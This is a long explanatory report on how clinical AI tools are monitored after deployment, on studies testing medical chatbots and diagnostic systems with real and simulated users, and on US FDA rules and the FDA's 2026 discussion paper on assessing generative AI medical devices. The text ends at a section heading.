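The most direct method is to have experts check a random sample of cases and plot the error rate on a control chart, a tool from industrial manufacturing with limits that mark the variation expected from chance. If a hospital checks 100 cases a month and the model normally gets 10% of them wrong, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, and the usual limits of three standard deviations are 1% and 19%. These limits are so wide that if the true error rate rose to 15%, the measured rate would cross the upper limit in only about one month out of ten.

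A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at finding small, lasting changes because it adds up evidence across cases. Suppose the hospital wants to detect a doubling of the odds of an error, here a rise from 10% to about 18%. Each error adds 0.60 to the total and each correct result subtracts 0.10, but the total never goes below zero. At the normal error rate, the total keeps returning to zero. At 18%, it climbs by about three points per 100 cases until it crosses a limit, which the hospital sets high enough to make false alarms rare.

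In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) applied such charts to the outputs of two commercial chest X-ray products, using stored images from two British NHS trusts. The outputs were mostly stable, but at one trust the radiographers and doctors who reviewed them became more likely to accept the AI's findings over ten sessions. The researchers suspect that these readers were checking less carefully, but the readers may instead have learned when the software was reliable. Each trust had only four readers, and some of the researchers work for the company behind the monitoring platform. The study also lost part of its data because the platform kept raw records for only 30 days and the team extracted the second trust's records too late.

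Checking samples matters most where no human reads the cases. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that such a system has passed as normal. If the system wrongly passes one X-ray in 1,000, radiologists would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one mistake.

### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

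A drift alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the model has got worse. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested this with two public chest X-ray models. They altered images in 30 ways, including blurring, rotating and darkening them. A monitor of the models' internal representation of each image raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations, and a monitor of their outputs for 52%. They then changed the internal representation in a way that could not affect any output. The representation monitor still raised an alarm every time, while the output monitor never did.

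Measures based on outputs best predicted how much the models' probabilities had deteriorated, but a measure based on the internal representation best predicted the loss in AUROC. The choice of monitor therefore depends on which kind of failure matters, and the results don't justify monitoring outputs alone. Both models also performed below the standard the researchers had set in advance, and blurring an image only roughly imitates the effect of a new scanner. The experiment shows convincingly that an alarm can occur without harm, but it doesn't establish which monitor a hospital should buy.

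No test on the inputs will detect a concept shift, such as a fall in patients' risk after treatment improves. Checking accuracy on an unrepresentative sample can also hide a problem. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of men and 20% of women, and each month the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women because those were once the proportions among its patients. If nine in ten patients are now women, the true error rate is 18.5%, but the check will still give about 6.5%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that drift tests are useful even where a hospital already tracks accuracy.

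Outcomes can also arrive too late. A hospital learns within hours or days whether a patient had a brain haemorrhage, but it needs a month to measure 30-day readmissions and two or three years to count interval cancers. In the meantime, it can only monitor the AI system's inputs and outputs or ask experts for a provisional judgement.

The most awkward problem, raised in the first section, is that successful treatment makes correct warnings look like false alarms. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) considers a model that predicts readmission, where doctors respond to a high score by booking an early follow-up appointment. If 30 of 100 flagged patients would have been readmitted and the appointments prevent 15 of those readmissions, the model's PPV falls from 30% to 15%. If the developer then retrains the model on the new records, the model will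 rate such patients as low risk, and doctors may stop booking the appointments that kept them out of hospital. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work showing that careless updating can degrade a model in this way.

A model can also look accurate because its use harms patients. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients will do badly and the prediction will seem correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that such a model can keep a good AUROC after deployment. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because a useful prediction should lead doctors to change some patients' outcomes, and the old probabilities would then no longer fit.

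One partial solution is to adjust for who received treatment, as *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) does with a CUSUM chart. The chart is valid if doctors choose whom to treat only on recorded characteristics, or if any bias in their choice stays constant over time. The first condition is doubtful, since doctors often treat a patient who simply looks ill. If doctors trust the model enough to treat nearly everyone it flags, there is also little data on how flagged patients fare without treatment. A randomised comparison would avoid the problem, for example by introducing alerts on randomly chosen wards before others.

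### What US rules require

No general US rule requires the maker of an AI device to keep measuring its accuracy after sale, and the binding duties mostly concern visible failures. Under the FDA's reporting regulation, 21 CFR Part 803, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules work better for obvious failures, such as a broken pump, than for a gradual loss of accuracy. If a radiologist catches a bleed that the software missed, there is no injury to report. If the radiologist misses it too, people may never connect the injury with the software. The duties also apply only to software that counts as a medical device, and MedTech Dive (2026) reports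 that the FDA exempted some additional decision support tools at the start of 2026.

Federal law also lets the FDA approve some future updates in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result the new version must achieve, and what could go wrong. For example, the maker of a haemorrhage detector might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if sensitivity stays above 95% on a fixed set of scans. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

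The FDA's current guidance on such plans for AI dates from August 2025. Submitting a plan is optional, but a manufacturer that has submitted one must follow it to avoid filing a new application. A plan makes repairs faster, but someone still has to notice that the model needs repair.

The FDA's advice on monitoring AI devices is in a draft guidance on their whole life cycle, published in January 2025. It was still a draft in early 2026, when Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said the agency was reviewing comments and planned to issue a final version. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had placed it on the B-list, which has lower priority than the A-list. Even a final version would only recommend monitoring, because FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

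On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked hospitals and companies how they monitor AI devices in practice. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that the usual tests on stored data are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA asked which measures people use, what triggers a closer look, and how they define a decline in performance. The request states that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Such basic questions suggest that the FDA had not yet settled on a standard it could impose. A separate proposal on generative AI, discussed in a later section, would rely more on monitoring and less on evidence gathered before sale.

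*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those did not check continuously for drift.

ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical devices, has a contract with the FDA to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced this on November 18, 2026, and said that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, and the project creates no new duties. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI, and has begun to receive them.

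Schabacker advised hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who can override it immediately, who can suspend it across a unit, and who determines when it is safe to switch back on. Michigan had a committee with the authority to act in 2020, so it could respond to the nurses' complaints without first proving why the alerts had increased.

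## Medical chatbots: exam scores and results with real users

Hospital staff use sepsis alerts and scan-reading software to care for patients, but a chatbot such as ChatGPT can also advise a patient at home with no clinician involved. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and write replies to users' messages. LLMs do very well on medical licensing exams, but exam questions supply the relevant facts and usually a list of possible answers. A patient using a chatbot has to work out which symptoms to mention, understand the reply and decide what to do about it.

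### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people with those steps. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions the patient should consider.

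Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine they were the patient. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a web search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

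| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The users' own answers were much worse. Whichever model they used, they named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 45% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, and it chose the right course of action about as often.

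Part of the loss occurred because users told the models too little. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers sampled, the user's opening message left out important information, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. Users also overlooked correct suggestions. The models named a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but roughly half of those users left it out of their final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were correct. The users' final lists were 39% correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

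The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or might panic. On their own, the models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, so many decisions would have been wrong even with perfect communication. The study shows that these chatbots made no clear difference to the most important decision, whether to get help, but not that they made it worse.

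All three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models will improve results with users or only widen the gap between those results and exam scores. The 2026 tests of newer consumer chatbots discussed below can't settle this, because researchers wrote all the messages.

### How a rubric-based benchmark works

OpenAI's HealthBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. It is closer to real use than an exam because the model has to write a reply to a health conversation. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries to develop the 5,000 conversations. Physicians also wrote the rubrics, which list what a reply should and should not contain.

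In an invented example of this kind of scoring, a user writes that her 70-year-old father has had a tight chest since lunch and asks whether he should take an antacid.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises calling an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Asks about breathlessness or sweating | +5 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests taking an antacid and waiting | −8 | No | Yes |
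| Score | | 13/18 = 72% | 0/18 = 0% |

A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria each reply meets. Each reply's score is the points it earned divided by the positive points available, and the benchmark result is the average score over all conversations.

This method gives partial credit and can penalise dangerous advice, which a multiple-choice exam can't do as easily. But it depends heavily on which criteria the physicians thought of. Reply A would get 72% whether it mentioned the ambulance in the first sentence or the ninth paragraph, unless a criterion covered that. The grader also doesn't have to act on the reply, as a worried daughter would.

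An average score can hide the failures that matter most. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models doubled their average score within a year, but that their performance was a third lower in the worst case. The models still did not reliably handle emergencies or ask for missing information.

### Do medical benchmarks measure the right thing?

The main objection to medical benchmarks is that they may lack construct validity. A high score may measure only medical knowledge, although developers present it as a sign that a model can help patients. Bean and colleagues tested this using 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. Models nearly always scored higher on these questions than their users did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.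 Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so they were of little use for predicting which scenarios users would do badly on.

Some benchmark designers accept much of this. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, write that one-turn quizzes risk overstating what models can do. They respond by building benchmarks in which the model has to ask for the facts it needs. Benchmarks are also faster than user studies. A developer can run one on every new version in hours, while a study with 1,298 people takes months. Benchmarks are also useful for rejecting models that score badly, even if a high score is a poor reason to trust one. A model that doesn't know the symptoms of meningitis is unlikely to help a patient who has it.

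Simulated patients are a compromise between exams and tests with real users. A second language model receives the scenario and plays the patient, so the test includes a conversation and costs little to repeat. Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right course of action 57% of the time, well above the human results. They also varied too little, since for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

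The simulations were poor at predicting where people would struggle. When simulated patients chose the right action 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real users did so only about two to three points more often, and that estimate was very uncertain. There was no relationship between how well simulated patients and real users named conditions. A simulated patient can reveal whether a chatbot asks sensible questions, but these simulated patients evidently did not forget, misunderstand or ignore things the way people do.

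The objection is strongest for chatbots that advise the public. Clinicians should find a model's knowledge easier to use, because they know which findings to report and can recognise a bad suggestion. But Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with an LLM did only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the LLM alone.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The strongest recent evidence of capability comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in a study that *Science* published in October 2026. The 2025 preprint by Nori and colleagues explains the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

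1. The AI system or doctor reads two or three sentences about the patient.
2. They ask questions and order tests. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what they ask for. If the file lacks a test result, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the case.
3. They commit to a diagnosis, and another model compares it with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same.
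4. Software adds up the cost of the visits and tests.

Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's answers. They flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who keeps a ranked list of diagnoses and another who argues against the leading one. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's stomach surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

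Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

These differences are large and probably reflect a real advantage in working through a written case. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that much of the improvement came from the underlying models rather than the panel, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best. In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 model alone got 79% of cases right at an average cost of $7,850 per case. Adding the MAI-DxO panel raised accuracy only to 80% but cut the average cost to $2,397.

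The comparison also put the doctors at somewhat of a disadvantage. In practice, generalists would refer most of the journal's cases to specialists, who did not take part. And if physicians can name the diagnosis in only 47% of typical emergency cases, the test may require more than the job does. An emergency doctor often needs to decide who can safely go home, and can do that without knowing exactly what is wrong.

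Simulated cases leave out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. The gatekeeper answers accurately and in clinical language, while a real patient may forget to mention a drug or play down a symptom. In the simulation, someone has already examined the patient and recorded the findings. Every journal case has a diagnosis worth publishing, so they can't show how often the system would order a biopsy for a person with nothing seriously wrong. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft plans a study at a US medical centre in which real patients will use the system directly.

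A separate study, published in *Science* in April 2026, was closer to clinical practice because it used real emergency records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers in Boston tested an OpenAI model at three points in each patient's care, from arrival to admission. The model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). But hospital staff had talked to the patients and written the records, and the model's answers did not determine anyone's treatment.

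### A randomised trial in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to an OpenAI model during the visit and displays a red alert if something looks wrong or harmful. The officer can ignore the alert, and the patient never sees it.

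In early results from nearly 40,000 visits, OpenAI and Penda reported that clinicians using an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) adds that all the clinicians surveyed who used the tool thought it had improved their care.

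*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better when clinicians had the tool, which used GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

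Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjusted and unadjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and only 9% of the control group. The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one extra, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is quite possible.

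Experts also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses and treatment plans clearly higher in the AI group. These ratings may overstate the improvement in care, because the tool comments on what officers write and so could improve the notes more than the care. For example, the trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model.

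How officers responded to the red alerts may explain why better advice did not lead to clearly better health. The experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified 72% of the time. As in the Oxford study, much of the advice's value seems to have been lost in how people used it.

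The trial could have missed some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda officer who credits the tool with helping her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Such cases are rare, and the harm from missing one may take longer than 14 days to appear. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest effects on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Rare harms would be just as hard to detect. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards.

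Other randomised trials are starting to appear. Agweyu and colleagues cite two from 2026, one of a chatbot for primary care and one of a chatbot for the transition from primary care to a specialist.

### Consumer chatbots and the decision to seek care

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triaged patients are sent to care too late, and over-triaged patients are sent too early or when they could have stayed at home. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, the company reported that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

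In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases in 16 versions each. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. It also over-triaged 65% of the cases that patients could have managed at home, mostly by suggesting a routine appointment. It did better on cases of intermediate urgency, getting 93% right when patients needed a doctor within weeks.

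The 52% figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only four case descriptions of two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved asthma. In an additional test on strokes and three other textbook emergencies, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses.

The study also included a case of suicidal thoughts in which a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses, but in none when the message also included normal test results, which had no bearing on the danger. The answer format can't easily explain this difference.

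Ramaswamy and colleagues required each answer to be a single letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, repeated the test with six newer models, varying the wording of the cases and the form of the answer. The emergencies here are the same four cases.

| Wording and answer | All cases answered acceptably | Emergencies under-triaged |
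|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84% | 21% |

With the patient's wording, every free-text answer scored as under-triage recommended same-day care. Many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if blood sugar was above a certain level. The graders had to match these answers to one of the lettered options, and they chose "within 24–48 hours". A physician who checked some of the answers often disagreed with the official solution rather than the model.

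This is a strong criticism of the 52% figure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models, and their physician reviewed only a small sample. A conditional answer also works only if the patient checks their blood sugar and acts on the result, and the Oxford study gives some reason to doubt that patients will. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the chatbot ask questions and giving it scripted answers before scoring its advice. That would be a clear improvement, but the test still wouldn't involve real users.

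Newer models also differ from one another. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on questions about breathing problems.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, all questions | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| Under-triage, high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Over-triage, all questions | 5% | 7% | 7% |

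Even a low error rate affects many people when a chatbot has 40 million daily users. Suppose one in 1,000 of them has an emergency. If the chatbot underestimates the urgency of 5% of those emergencies, it misses 2,000 a day. If it wrongly sends 5% of everyone else to hospital, it causes about two million needless visits a day. Because emergencies are rare among users, a test made up mostly of serious cases would be a poor measure of how often the chatbot sends people to hospital needlessly.

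### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for tools that assist clinicians. The Kenyan trial supports using such a tool as a cheap extra check, provided that a clinician examines the patient and can reject the advice. It doesn't support replacing clinicians or claiming that patients will recover faster. MAI-DxO's results make it a promising source of second opinions on difficult cases, but a hospital should first run it on its own patients without showing doctors its advice, and then test whether doctors make better decisions with it. Breast screening has already had a randomised trial of doctors working with AI.

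Using a chatbot to explain a diagnosis that a doctor has already made is less risky than using it to help somebody decide whether chest pain can wait. The Oxford study gives no reason to prefer the 2024 chatbots to a web search for that decision. A provider that claims its newer model is better should test it with ordinary users, including people who write badly or leave things out, and measure what they decide to do.

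Chatbot advice has the weakest support when no clinician checks it. A high diagnostic score on written cases is not enough, because the chatbot would also have to get the facts from the patient and recognise when nothing is wrong. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, calls performance in real triage the "litmus test" for these products. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest these products may need safety tests before sale, as medical devices do. The next section covers a proposal to the FDA for testing them much as clinicians are tested.

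The fair comparison for a chatbot is with what patients would otherwise do, which may be to see a doctor, search the web or wait. Requiring that a chatbot never miss an emergency would be unreasonable, because people without one miss them too. In the Oxford study, the control group chose the wrong course of action more than half the time. A chatbot with a moderate error rate could still be worth using for people who would otherwise get no care, but a trial would have to include such people to show it.

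## The FDA's proposal to assess generative AI as clinicians are assessed

On August 18, 2026, the FDA suggested assessing medical devices that use generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content) in a similar way to doctors. Doctors pass exams, practise under supervision and face further checks during their careers, but nobody tests them on every case they might see. The FDA made the suggestion in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public.

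Evaluators usually test medical software on a representative sample of inputs. The FDA thinks generative AI's range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A chatbot's users can type anything, and the same question can get a different answer the next day.

The paper creates no duties. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington, warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance took years longer. In the meantime, the FDA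 may set policy through individual decisions. It accepted the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

The paper also covers only medical devices and does not settle which functions count as devices. According to MedTech Dive, commercial chatbots like those in the previous section currently fall outside the FDA's oversight.

### Has the FDA already authorised a generative device?

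A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but that none were enabled by generative AI. But the law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance for its app, which it describes as the first medical software with patient-facing language models. The app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin.

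The FDA's records largely explain the conflict. The clearance documents (FDA, 2025) describe an app that lets patients report blood sugar and symptoms by voice or chat, but calculates the dose solely from a plan set by the patient's clinician. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* doesn't mention generative AI, and it requires later changes to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", so the same inputs always give the same dose. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* likewise describes a language model for the conversation and a locked algorithm for the dose.

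No authorised device appears to let generative AI make the clinical decision, but one apparently uses it to talk to patients. Whether that device counts as "generative AI-enabled" depends partly on the definition. The conversation still affects safety, because if the app records a blood sugar of 180 as 80, even a reliable formula will give the wrong dose. The FDA cleared the app based on software and usability tests, without a clinical study.

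In November 2026, the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to a more ambitious product, software that drafts radiology reports, according to the company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation does not authorise the company to sell it.

### The risk grid

The FDA would first place each function on a grid. The horizontal axis shows how independently the function acts, from providing information that points to no particular action, to providing information that directs the user, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The vertical axis shows how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

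Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices cleared, so it has an interest in the outcome.

| Function | Independence | Harm if wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Directs the user | Limited | Low |
| Telling a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin | Directs the user | Severe | High |
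| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Severe | Highest |

The FDA ranks functions by the harm an error could cause as well as by their autonomy. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat also acts autonomously, but it ranks below the stroke example, where the wrong drug could cause fatal bleeding.

Companies could not lower a function's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to its advice. Reviewers would also consider whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction. Sending too many people to hospital would count as harm, as would sending too few. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that even a measurement can be risky if users cannot check it, and that the same output may be riskier when used by a generalist than by a specialist.

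The FDA may also treat advice to patients as riskier than advice to clinicians. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, objects to this presumption and wants the risk rating to depend on what happens between the AI's output and any action based on it. That is reasonable for an app that prepares questions for a later appointment. But users in the Oxford study often overlooked correct suggestions, so some extra caution seems justified when patients act alone.

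A bigger weakness is that the grid doesn't yet determine how a device is regulated. Covington points out that the FDA has not said what level of evidence each region requires, or how the regions relate to the three legal risk classes for devices. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories.

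### Ten elements to benchmark

The assessment before sale would have two parts, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Benchmarking means running the device through many test cases without patients. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's use and risk.

For each element, the right-hand column gives a possible test of an invented app that goes further than UpDoc's. Adults with type 2 diabetes chat with this app, and the language model itself recommends their insulin dose for the coming week.

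| Group | Element | Illustrative test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | A user mentions feeling shaky and confused during a chat about meals |
| Safety | Staying within scope | A user repeatedly asks for a dose for a child with type 1 diabetes |
| Safety | Admitting uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | Half the week's readings are missing |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | The user also has kidney disease |
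| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Readings are high because the user has been skipping doses |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation and measurement | A reading arrives in a different unit |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | The user reads poorly |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | The same facts arrive in another order and wording |
| Generalizability | Performance across subgroups | Users speak different dialects |
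| Agentic | Planning and using tools safely | The app can order insulin, and must wait for a clinician's approval |

The agentic element applies only to systems that carry out several steps themselves. An app can't pass the safety tests by refusing to answer, because excessive refusal also counts as a failure.

Innolitics expects shared benchmarks to give reviewers scores they can compare across products. But the FDA acknowledges that a model may have been trained on public test questions, that scores may bunch near the maximum, and that the test cases may not represent real patients. It asks whether independent organisations could hold secret test sets.

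The comparison with medical exams is also limited, because a new doctor has done years of supervised work with patients as well as passing exams. Exams can leave out many ordinary abilities because nearly every candidate has them, but a language model may lack some of these. The Oxford study gives good reason to doubt that exam scores predict a model's results with real users. Relatedly, the Chamber asks the FDA to judge performance on defined tasks and avoid claims of general "competency".

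### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Clinical confirmation checks the device in conditions closer to actual use. The FDA describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the device. For the insulin app, they might look like this:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** Researchers run the app on past patients' messages and readings, and compare its doses with what clinicians chose. They may add synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
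2. **Shadow deployment.** The app produces recommendations for a clinic's current patients, while nurses who can't see them set the doses.
3. **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors chat with the app, and some mention a symptom only if it asks.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Diabetes specialists judge the app's advice on real cases, perhaps without knowing whether it came from the app or a colleague.
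5. **Prospective study.** Patients use the app, and researchers record their blood sugar and any dangerous lows, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study, and asks companies how they would justify their choice. The insulin app probably should need one. Shadow deployment suits a chatbot poorly because patients can't answer questions they don't see. Actors can answer the questions, but they don't inject the insulin, so only a prospective study would show whether patients understand the recommended dose and take it. Testing for a rash app could reasonably stop at an earlier stage.

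### Judging the answers

Open-ended advice often has no single right answer, so adjudicators have to judge it. The FDA wants them to be independent of both the device company and the model's developer. It would allow a language model to be an adjudicator if it meets the same requirement. Innolitics, which has promoted the idea since 2024, argues that a company could have experts grade 1,000 reports and use those grades to train a model to grade the rest.

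This would save a lot of money, but an organisationally independent AI judge can still make the same mistakes as the device. In the brain haemorrhage study described in the section on monitoring, all five checking models repeated nearly a quarter of the detector's errors. Human experts would therefore need to keep checking a random sample, including cases where the device and the AI judge agree.

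The FDA also has to decide what counts as good enough. It suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. Wilson Sonsini notes that the clinician and the AI could also be tested as a team, or the device could be compared with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be none. For example, an insulin app could do worse than a panel of specialists but better than leaving patients to wait months for an appointment.

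### Why the model alone is not enough

The FDA would test the finished device that people use, not the foundation model (the general-purpose model) it is built on. The device company adds instructions, reference documents, safety filters and a user interface, and each of these can change the advice. For example, two insulin apps could use the same model, but only one might instruct it to ask about missed doses. A high score for the model would therefore be weak evidence of how well either app works.

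The supplier may also change the model after the device goes on sale. Suppose the insulin app's supplier replaces its model. The app company repeats the original benchmarks and finds that the new version still recognises emergencies, but tells far more people with harmless symptoms to go to hospital. The company goes back to the old version, if its contract allows, until it can fix the problem.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options for handling such changes, from recording them in the company's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation before they take effect. A predetermined change control plan could cover changes the company can foresee. Companies can use these options only if they know the model has changed, so the FDA also asks how they should detect updates. Innolitics has proposed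 repeating a standard test every night.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file", in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information such as the training data, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. Device companies could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that these companies would still have to prove their own devices safe and effective. The FDA raises the concern that developers may see little reason to take part.

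### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

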